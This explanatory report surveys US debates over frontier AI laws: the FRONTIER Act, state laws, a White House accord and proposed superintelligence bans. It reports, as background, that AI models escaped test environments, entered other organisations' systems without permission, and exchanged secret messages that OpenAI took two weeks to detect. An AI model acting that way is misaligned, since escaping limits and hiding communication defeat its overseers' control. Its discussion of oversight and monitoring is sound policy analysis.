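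The June draft, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was a much broader bill that also covered the workforce, education and research. Its two sponsors wrote in an accompanying article that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

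On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting), which deals only with catastrophic risk. The bill went mainly to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

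The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows California's definition of catastrophic risk with small changes and divides developers into three groups. Each group also has the duties of the groups above it in this table.

| Developer | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
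| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Let a federally licensed evaluator assess the company's safeguards at least every six months |

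An auditor checks each year whether a company has followed its own framework, and every six months a licensed evaluator judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough and recommends corrections if they aren't. The company then has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the evaluator has another seven to give an opinion on the answer. Both the company's plans and the evaluator's opinion go to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which none of the three state laws does.

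The bill, though, counts safeguards as "good enough" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An evaluator who expected a model to cure several major diseases could accept a substantial chance of disaster, while another could reach the opposite conclusion from the same test results. The bill leaves evaluators to propose their own methods, which the under secretary must approve. Much would therefore depend on regulations that nobody has written.

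The bill also defines a critical incident more broadly than the state laws do. Under those laws, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so a developer in OpenAI's position might not have had to report it, unless it met another part of the definition, such as the one on deceiving the developer. The FRONTIER Act has no injury condition, so the attack would almost certainly have counted. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, a Republican co-sponsor, cited it as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

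**Emergency powers.** The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that a company was still training or using only in-house. A first order could take effect at once and last up to 45 days. After giving the company a chance to request a hearing, the secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it based on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The same section would bar all other officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. A president who cited such a risk could no longer improvise, as Trump boasted of having done with Anthropic.

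The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that laws already in force would survive, but the ban covers enforcement as well as adoption, which suggests that the Act would displace the core of all three state laws. The preemption has no end date, whereas the June draft's would have lasted three years. States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children, and control their own purchases of AI systems. Their whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they aren't on the list of forbidden subjects.

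State attorneys general could still sign up to receive the reports and sue companies for violating the federal rules, although a federal lawsuit would take priority. California and New York already let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of their own. Illinois does the same for its entire act if the federal rule includes comparable audits. Congress could therefore spare companies much duplicate work without preempting state law.

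### Trahan's planned revision

Pressure to strengthen the bill began within weeks. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked for a September committee session to amend it. In response to the Hugging Face attack, he wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

After the election, Trahan announced a more extensive revision. Such requirements had "once felt like the best we could hope for in a Republican-controlled Congress", she wrote, but now they were "table stakes". She wants three main changes:

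- Independent evaluators would have "embedded access" to the largest laboratories. The July bill entitles evaluators to the staff, systems and records they need, but only on request. People who work inside a laboratory could notice a problem that they would not have known to ask about.
- Developers would have to report near misses as well as critical incidents. If a model tried to escape and a safeguard stopped it, the government would learn of the attempt. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of this kind, because near misses are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.
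- The government could order specific corrections, or pause a model, when a developer failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately.

The largest change is to the government's power to pause a model. The July bill allows a suspension only if a catastrophe is imminent. Under the revision, inadequate safeguards would be enough. Officials would not have to show that a disaster was close, which may be impossible when nobody fully understands a model's abilities. But they would also have much more discretion, and could suspend a company's main product over a disagreement about what counts as adequate. Trahan presents the revision as her own work, informed by months of feedback, and not as a joint draft with Obernolte, who may not accept all of it.

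### Are such laws too weak?

The people most worried about catastrophe often object that reports and audits wouldn't prevent one. Roll Call reported in June that a safety group thought the federal draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". Under the state laws, a developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards. It can finish a risk assessment, publish an alarming result and release the model the same day. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to be liable for it, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

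Outside checks are also limited by the available tests, since even an honest and well-paid auditor can miss an ability that no existing test reveals. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems.

Supporters reply that publicity and legal liability change behavior before anyone pays a fine. In California, a company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so rivals, journalists and its own staff can see the change. An employee who assesses catastrophic risks can report a serious danger to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Supporters also see the present laws as a beginning. Subramanyam called the FRONTIER Act "not perfect" and "only the first step", and said the country needed a bill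 that could "actually pass this Congress and get signed into law".

These replies don't show that the state laws would prevent a catastrophe. A determined or careless company could comply with all three and still release a dangerous model. The laws are useful mainly for the information they would give governments and the public. The FRONTIER Act is less open to the objection. Its ordinary fines can reach $1 million for each day a violation continues, or $365 million over a year, and an emergency order could stop a model before anyone was harmed. It also has weaknesses that its sponsors tend not to mention. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so if dangerous models became cheaper to train, regulators could not extend the law to them. Licensed evaluators would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed willful misconduct,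 although they could lose their licenses if models they had approved proved unsafe. Until January 2029, the officials who wrote the rules and issued the orders would also work for a president who has called the danger a hoax.

Subramanyam's point about what can pass still applies, though the election has changed it. Democrats will control both chambers, but a bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. A stricter bill that lost Obernolte and the other Republican sponsors would have little chance before 2029.

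### Do they protect the largest companies?

Another objection, which Amodei acknowledged in his essay, is that large developers want rules that hurt smaller rivals. A newer company would have to hire the lawyers and safety staff that a large one already has, and might have to meet standards that its competitors had helped to write. Trade groups criticized the Illinois bill over liability, standards and its effects on open-source work, according to Particle News.

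Supporters answer mainly by pointing to the thresholds. Representative Scott Franklin of Florida, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it covered "only the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and spared start-ups "unnecessary federal red tape". His description is mostly accurate. The most expensive duties start at $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so the biggest companies would pay for evaluators that their smaller competitors would not need, which if anything narrows the advantage of size.

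The objection is stronger for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would normally extend to modified versions of a suspended model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't retrieve copies of weights it has published. The bill would bind outsiders only if they knew of the order and were acting with the developer, so the company might not be liable for what strangers did. Still, the prospect of such an order could discourage it from publishing weights, which would help rivals that keep theirs secret.

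Exempting smaller companies also makes the laws weaker. All four texts use revenue to decide who must publish a safety framework. A new laboratory with no wealthy parent company could spend several billion dollars training a model as capable as OpenAI's and have no duty to write a framework or hire an auditor until it began to sell something. Congress could close this gap by basing these duties only on spending or computing power, but it would then have to regulate some of the start-ups that Franklin and Wiener promised to leave alone.

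## The case for light rules and a single national standard

Opponents of state AI safety laws would let companies design their own safeguards and leave any new rules to Congress. They rarely argue that AI needs no rules. The best-known supporters of this position are Trump, Vice President JD Vance and David Sacks. Vance says the government should "regulate smartly". Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network on their side, asks for a national framework. Its funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

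Vance gave the fullest statement of this case at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He listed four aims: to keep America's lead in AI, resist excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological censorship and make sure workers benefit (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). He warned that too much regulation might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). He seems to expect AI to raise productivity and wages on the scale of an industrial revolution, so he counts delay as a harm in itself. Richards, writing about the speech for the US Chamber of Commerce, favored new rules that rely mainly on existing laws.

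### Fifty state rulebooks

A developer usually sells the same model in every state. If states demand different tests, reports and deadlines, the company has to comply with all of them, which is hardest for a start-up with no legal department. Trump gave this as a reason for his December 2025 order against state AI laws. Supporters of preemption also argue that no company wants to build a separate model for California, so in practice California's legislature sets rules for people in Texas who never voted for it.

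The argument depends on state laws differing from one another and applying to small firms. That is often true of AI laws in general. States have passed separate laws on chatbots, deepfakes, hiring and privacy, and many affect companies far smaller than OpenAI. But the three state laws on catastrophic risk are largely alike and require little of start-ups.

The burden could still grow. Illinois has already added an audit requirement that California dropped, and other states may make their own changes. More companies will also pass the computing threshold as training gets cheaper. Preemption therefore makes more sense as protection against many future state laws than as relief from the three that exist now.

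A strict federal law would end the patchwork of state laws as surely as a lenient one, so the patchwork is not a reason to make the national standard light. Supporters of preemption also seldom consider that it can keep states from writing laws that Congress could use as models. If the Senate had kept the ban on state AI laws that it rejected 99 to 1 in 2025, Illinois might never have passed its audit requirement, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have had no working text to copy.

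### The race with China

The Trump administration's AI plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), treats "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. Whoever leads in AI may gain better weapons, stronger cyber defenses and faster economic growth. The lead might also widen by itself, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. On this view, American restraint would not make the world safer, because the dangerous model would still be built by a Chinese developer that American officials could not inspect.

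The race with China counts against a particular law only if the law slows American companies enough to matter and China does not slow down in return. An incident report or a yearly audit takes a developer little time, but a mandatory pause takes longer. At the start of December 2026, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). If America's lead is only a few months, waiting that long with every new generation could use up much of it. The race with China is therefore a serious objection to Amodei's pause and to the Sanders-Casar ban, but a weak one to SB 53.

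Some safety rules, such as state requirements to secure model weights, would even help protect America's lead. If a Chinese agency stole the weights of the best American model, China would catch up immediately, however lightly Washington regulated.

It is harder to judge whether China would also slow down. The administration expected to discuss AI governance with Xi Jinping in September, so it apparently thinks some agreement with him is possible. But a limit on AI development would be of little use to either government unless it could check that the other was complying, and nobody has yet produced a deal that allows this. Vance doesn't treat the race as ruling out regulation. Asked on September 14 about calls for a pause, he said the United States should "do things smartly" and "stay ahead of the curve", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026).

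### Vance's "Trojan horse"

In the same conversation with reporters, Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them", which seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". His worry is about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains enough influence over its own regulation to profit from it.

Vance did not explain what the companies hoped to gain, but the usual answer is protection from competitors. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would lose 0.2% of it, while one with $100 million would lose 20%. If the larger company also helped write the law, it could choose requirements it already met. The Patriot Post's *Why Are AI Companies Begging Washington to Regulate Them?* (2026) makes this case for conservative readers.

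Vance has been consistent about this. Before he became vice president, he called the companies' talk of existential risk a lobbying tactic and praised Lina Khan, Biden's chair of the Federal Trade Commission, for suing large technology firms, according to GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions*. In Paris he promised large and small developers a "level playing field", as London Business School noted in an analysis of the speech. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made a more generous version of the argument in 2023, in which AI safety campaigners may be sincere and still end up serving AI executives. He compared the campaigners to the Baptists who supported Prohibition for moral reasons, and the executives to the bootleggers who got rich from it.

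The leading laboratories do influence the rules, as Anthropic did with SB 1047. It is less clear that the rules hurt their smaller rivals, because the state laws and the FRONTIER Act put their heaviest costs on the largest developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta also fought SB 1047, which suggests that safety laws do not reliably protect big companies.

Sacks has called Amodei's December plan regulatory capture too. The pause would be an odd way for a leading company to protect itself, because rivals could use the 60 to 90 days to catch up. The plan's compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators fit the accusation better, at least if newcomers had to pay for them before they had much revenue.

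Critics on the left suspect the companies as well. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue that Anthropic and OpenAI are spending money so fast that their finances, not safety, could be the real reason for a slowdown. They may be right about the motive, but a company can want a useful rule for selfish reasons. Regulatory capture is better judged from the text of the rule: who has to comply, what it costs them and who sets the standards.

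### Doubts about the forecasts

Sacks attributes much of the alarm about AI to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, Basu reported. Trump goes further and calls the danger a hoax. A more careful version of their objection, which doesn't accuse anyone of lying, is that AI has never caused a catastrophe, so estimates of the risk come from judgment rather than past cases. A law's costs would begin at once, but if no disaster followed, nobody would know whether the law had prevented one.

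Past warnings about AI give the doubters some support. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. The company released the model later that year, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents also goes far beyond anything that has happened.

Sacks's version holds only if the warnings are insincere, or at least organized for political ends. He is right that they have money behind them, since Anthropic backs a super PAC network that supports stronger safeguards. But the opposite view is well funded too, and a forecast's funding doesn't make it false.

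The careful version of this case assumes that the evidence of risk is too thin to justify the burden of a law, but that evidence has been growing. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. None of these was a catastrophe, but in each a model went beyond the limits its developer had set. Platformer wrote that a new frontier model had administration officials reconsidering AI safety, a year after they had "all but sneered" at it. Vance said in September that the risk was "something that we're concerned by".

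*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also warned prospective investors, in the leaked prospectus for its planned share sale, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list remote dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But it could scare off investors, which makes it harder to believe that Anthropic invented the danger to influence an election.

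Uncertainty also doesn't always favor light rules. Not knowing how dangerous the models are is a good reason not to shut down the industry, but it is also a strong reason to make developers report what they find, which is most of what the state laws do.

### The federal framework and voluntary testing

The administration's alternative to the state laws has three parts: a proposal to Congress, voluntary testing, and an accord with the largest companies.

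In March 2026 the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations, the *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the framework, Congress would bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that it crosses state lines and affects national security. States could still protect children, punish fraud, decide where data centers may go and control their own use of AI. Existing agencies, rather than a new federal regulator, would oversee AI in their own fields, with help from standards written by industry.

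Congress has not enacted the framework, most of which concerns subjects other than catastrophic risk, such as children's safety, copyright, free speech and jobs. On frontier models, the White House asks mainly that national security agencies have the expertise to understand what the models can do and plan for the dangers, in consultation with developers. It does not ask Congress to make developers publish a safety plan, report incidents or hire an auditor. If Congress passed the framework as written, the central duties in the three state laws would probably disappear with no comparable federal duties to replace them, and each developer would decide for itself how to handle catastrophic risk.

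**Voluntary testing** is meant to fill part of that gap. The 2025 plan had already directed the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The voluntary framework that followed Trump's June 2026 order reportedly provides for testing up to 30 days before a model's public release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are reportedly taking part.

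When testing is voluntary, officials can change a test in days, while a legislature might need a year. Companies may also share more with a partner than with an agency that can fine them. But a company that expects an embarrassing result can decline the test, or take it and release the model anyway. The developers most likely to volunteer are those that already worry about safety.

### The order and accord of September 29

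On September 29, Trump signed an executive order and published an agreement with six companies. Both documents used the term "super intelligence". The order requires federal agencies to use that term instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Trump also asked Congress to write the new name into law.

The government's new vocabulary could confuse voters by making Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sound like a ban on all AI.

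The agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
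2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. At the White House that day, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

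The accord provides for outside audits, which California's SB 53 does not require, but the auditors report their findings to the company's own board. None of the four layers requires a company to disclose those findings to the government or the public, or to delay a release because of them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. He could still punish a company informally by attacking it in public or denying it federal business. The promises might be legally enforceable only through state law. A large developer that copied its accord promises into the safety framework it publishes under California's law would have to keep them or risk a fine. It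 would no longer face that risk if Congress overrode the state laws without imposing similar duties.

According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This was also an argument against self-policing, since a company can ignore its own safety team. An independent board committee might have made the warnings harder to dismiss, though its members would answer to the same shareholders, who want the next model released.

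Vance's own suspicion of large companies could also apply to the accord. Six very large companies have agreed to meet and write standards for their industry, and none of their smaller competitors signed. If a later Congress turned those standards into law, which the accord suggests might eventually make sense, start-ups would have to follow rules their biggest rivals wrote.

### Where supporters of light rules disagree

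Sacks treated the accord as the solution, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". He was warmer inside the White House, where he said "we can win safely" if the companies worked with the president, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Vance is harder to place because he distrusts companies that ask for regulation and also distrusts their power. He wants Congress and the White House to agree on any set of rules, "so that we actually are able to make it stick". That is a reason to prefer a statute to a voluntary accord, which any signer can abandon, or an executive order, which the next president can revoke.

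Obernolte has taken this line furthest. His FRONTIER Act would create the single national standard that the administration wants, but with binding safety duties attached. This bargain has become more attractive to supporters of light rules since the midterms, because a Democratic Congress is unlikely to override state laws without getting something in return. If they refuse it, they will probably lose the chance to help write federal duties and be unable to stop states from imposing their own.

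**OpenAI has moved toward binding rules** but has not fully joined either side. In February 2025, Altman dismissed the idea that Europe needed further restrictions on AI, Fortune (2025) reported. In June 2026 the company proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). This would make state rules on AI development the basis of the national standard, whereas the White House framework would override them and put little in their place.

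The day after the midterms, the company's chief of global affairs published a personal essay in *Special Edition*. Lehane (2026) called for a "third path" between people who would let AI advance "without speed limits" and those who would leave it to "a self-appointed elite", which could easily refer to Anthropic. He wants humans to remain in control of machines that exceed their abilities. A candidate could adopt his formula and still support almost any bill short of a ban.

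OpenAI's leaders were more specific in early December, when they said laboratories should prove that their safety measures work before building smarter systems. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also called for strict limits that day. Taken literally, OpenAI's demand is stricter than anything in the three state laws. Yet Brockman, the company's president, has personally funded Leading the Future, which campaigned against Alex Bores, who championed New York's law.

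## The case for slowing or stopping frontier AI development

OpenAI's leaders proposed in December that laboratories should have to prove their safety measures work before building smarter systems. That requirement could stop progress until someone had the proof. Some politicians and campaigners want governments to impose a halt by law. In Congress, they include Sanders, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Other supporters include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, and the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI. They disagree about what should stop and when it could start again.

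### What the proposals would stop, and for how long

Sanders's first step was a bill, announced with Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026, to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers other sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

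This moratorium has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws that provide for federal review of AI products before release, prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public. Those laws would also have to keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and let local communities reject them. One of the laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. A safety law alone would not restart construction if Congress couldn't agree on how to share the wealth.

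Companies could still train new models in the data centers they already had. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced on September 3, would restrict development itself. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Casar propose prison terms of up to 20 years for people who break the law. For companies, they propose a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to dissolve. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

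The ban would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Some existing models may already qualify. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which Brockman said might count as artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level abilities. Because the sponsors' definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match human performance, the ban could apply to Astra, which is already on sale. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to fix a model instead of destroying it.

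The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether these conditions were met, or how governments would enforce the ban. This vagueness probably helped it attract signers as different as Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon.

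ControlAI, a London-based group that lobbies British lawmakers, proposes national laws and licenses that would keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, followed by an international system of oversight, in *A Narrow Path* (2024). PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

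### The argument for a binding limit

Advocates of slowing or stopping frontier development argue that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than their developers are learning to control them. As evidence, Sanders and Casar cite the July escape at OpenAI. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 AI agents took part and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. If control keeps lagging, each generation of models will be harder to contain than the last, and eventually a failure might be impossible to reverse.

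The July escape shows that monitoring failed badly at one leading company, OpenAI. But OpenAI did eventually find the breach, so the escape doesn't show that control methods are falling further behind. Someone who expects those methods to catch up has much less reason to want a halt.

Supporters of a slowdown also argue that no company will stop alone. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their safeguards were no longer adequate for their models. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. Sanders's office complains that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office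 of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

A law could bind every American company at once, and a treaty could bind other countries. But the FRONTIER Act would bind every company too, so competition alone doesn't justify stopping development. Supporters of a halt must also argue that nobody knows how to control a system smarter than people. If that is true, an auditor has no adequate standard to apply, and the only safe rule is not to build the system. This claim is the hardest to test, because no one has yet had to control such a system.

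Some people who work on AI accept this argument. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Both endorsed the bill, though their statements can't show how common this view is among their colleagues.

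### How governments could check compliance

A government can't test whether a system exceeds human ability until someone has built it. To enforce a ban in time, it would have to watch for earlier signs, such as large numbers of chips, heavy electricity use and long training runs.

Data centers are a useful place to look for frontier AI training because a site large enough for it is hard to hide from the local power company. A 20-megawatt site could hold roughly 14,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022. At typical efficiency, they would need about seven months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's law. Newer chips would be faster. A developer could also spread the work over several smaller sites or find a way to train with less computing power, so any fixed limit would become weaker over time.

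The data center bill would let the secretary of energy issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and refuse future permits to companies that didn't comply. The secretary would also publish quarterly reports on matters such as each site's finances, water and energy use, noise and wages. The reports wouldn't have to cover the models trained there. An inspector could confirm that a company hadn't added a building but still not know whether it was training a dangerous model in an existing one. The superintelligence bill would fill this gap by having the new department monitor frontier systems at every stage.

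International checks could start with the supply of chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them and relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A few governments acting together could track most new advanced chips and inspect the data centers where they end up. Chips that companies have already bought would be harder to find.

### What would happen if China refused

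The Sanders-Casar pause would begin in the United States whether or not China agreed to one. The new department would then work with the State Department to seek agreements banning superintelligence elsewhere. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. He replied that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair answer to people who want companies to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address the possibility that Chinese developers would continue.

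The sponsors' answer includes export controls. The data center bill would ban exports of American chips and computers for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. Few countries, if any, have laws that cover AI safety, job losses, wealth sharing and electricity bills together, so the ban would probably apply to Britain and Japan as well as China. Chinese companies would lose legal access to new American hardware, but they could keep using the chips they had and buy Chinese ones, so the ban would probably slow China down without stopping it.

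Supporters of a halt also argue that a superintelligence nobody can control would be as dangerous to China as to the United States. If so, the Chinese government has its own reason to stop, and neither country would gain from winning the race. But if a very powerful system turned out to be controllable, a country that had stopped alone could be powerless against one that hadn't. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that treaty members might have to destroy a data center in a country that defied the treaty. Sanders and Casar propose diplomacy and export controls, and don't mention force in their summary.

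### New York's data center moratorium

In July 2026 New York became the first state to halt permits for large new data centers, for reasons that had little to do with catastrophic risk. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, had earlier backed a three-year pause. The legislature passed her one-year version on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

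In May, Governor Kathy Hochul said she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium". Instead of acting on the bill, which her office called complex and in need of more work, she announced her own moratorium by executive order on July 14. She then made it central to her reelection campaign, according to *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026).

| | Hochul's executive order | The legislature's bill |
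|---|---|---|
| Size of data center | 50 megawatts or more | 20 megawatts or more |
| What stops | Discretionary permits from the state environmental department | All new approvals from the same department |
| When it ends | When the state completes an environmental impact statement | After one year |
| Main exceptions | Sites used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care; applications already complete | Public research institutions; sites already under construction |
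| Electricity | No requirement for data centers to produce their own | Data centers must produce their own, part of it from renewable sources |

Hochul has described her pause as lasting about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). As introduced, the bill would let permits resume after a year, though the state would have 18 months to finish the study that new rules are supposed to be based on. Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the bill. On December 2 it had not yet reached her, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

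The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) requires the study to cover electricity, water, farmland, pollution, electronic waste, public subsidies and the effects on nearby communities. It doesn't mention what the models running in the data centers can do. The groups that urged Hochul to sign wrote about utility bills, the power grid, water, land and noise in a letter published by Food & Water Watch (2026). Hochul gave similar reasons. *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) quotes her as saying, "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill, deleted water supply, or noise pollution."

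Hochul's exceptions also make little sense as protection against catastrophe. By the earlier estimate, a 49-megawatt site, just small enough to escape the order, could train a frontier model in about three months. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they can redesign a project to stay under 50 megawatts. The order also gives research a general exemption, although the danger may begin in a laboratory. Developers can still build in other states, and Newsday noted that New York had not attracted the largest data centers anyway.

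### Why the two groups work together, and where they part

People worried about electricity bills and people worried about extinction can both support a ban on building data centers. Those worried about bills have local organizations and angry residents on their side. By March 2026, more than 100 communities had adopted data center moratoriums, according to Sanders's office. People worried about extinction lack a comparable local grievance, but they benefit when a canceled project slows the growth of computing power. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez address both concerns in one bill, along with fears about jobs and surveillance.

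Some politicians belong to both camps. Alex Bores, who championed New York's RAISE Act, also co-sponsored the data center bill in the Assembly, as did a Republican, Anil Beephan Jr., according to PRIA's *Enacts the responsible data center development act*. The opponents also include conservative activists. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* describes protests by Humans First, a group chaired by the longtime Tea Party figure Amy Kremer. Conservative outlets have disavowed the group, and critics call it a front for the left.

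The alliance is likely to weaken when developers offer to pay. Hochul wants data centers to bring their own power or pay extra for it, and her administration suggests they provide local benefits worth $1 million per megawatt. A town that received $50 million and saw no increase in its electricity bills might welcome a 50-megawatt site. Campaigners against superintelligence would gain nothing, because the same models would run there. Moving a project to another state would also satisfy the original site's neighbors without reducing the risk from AI.

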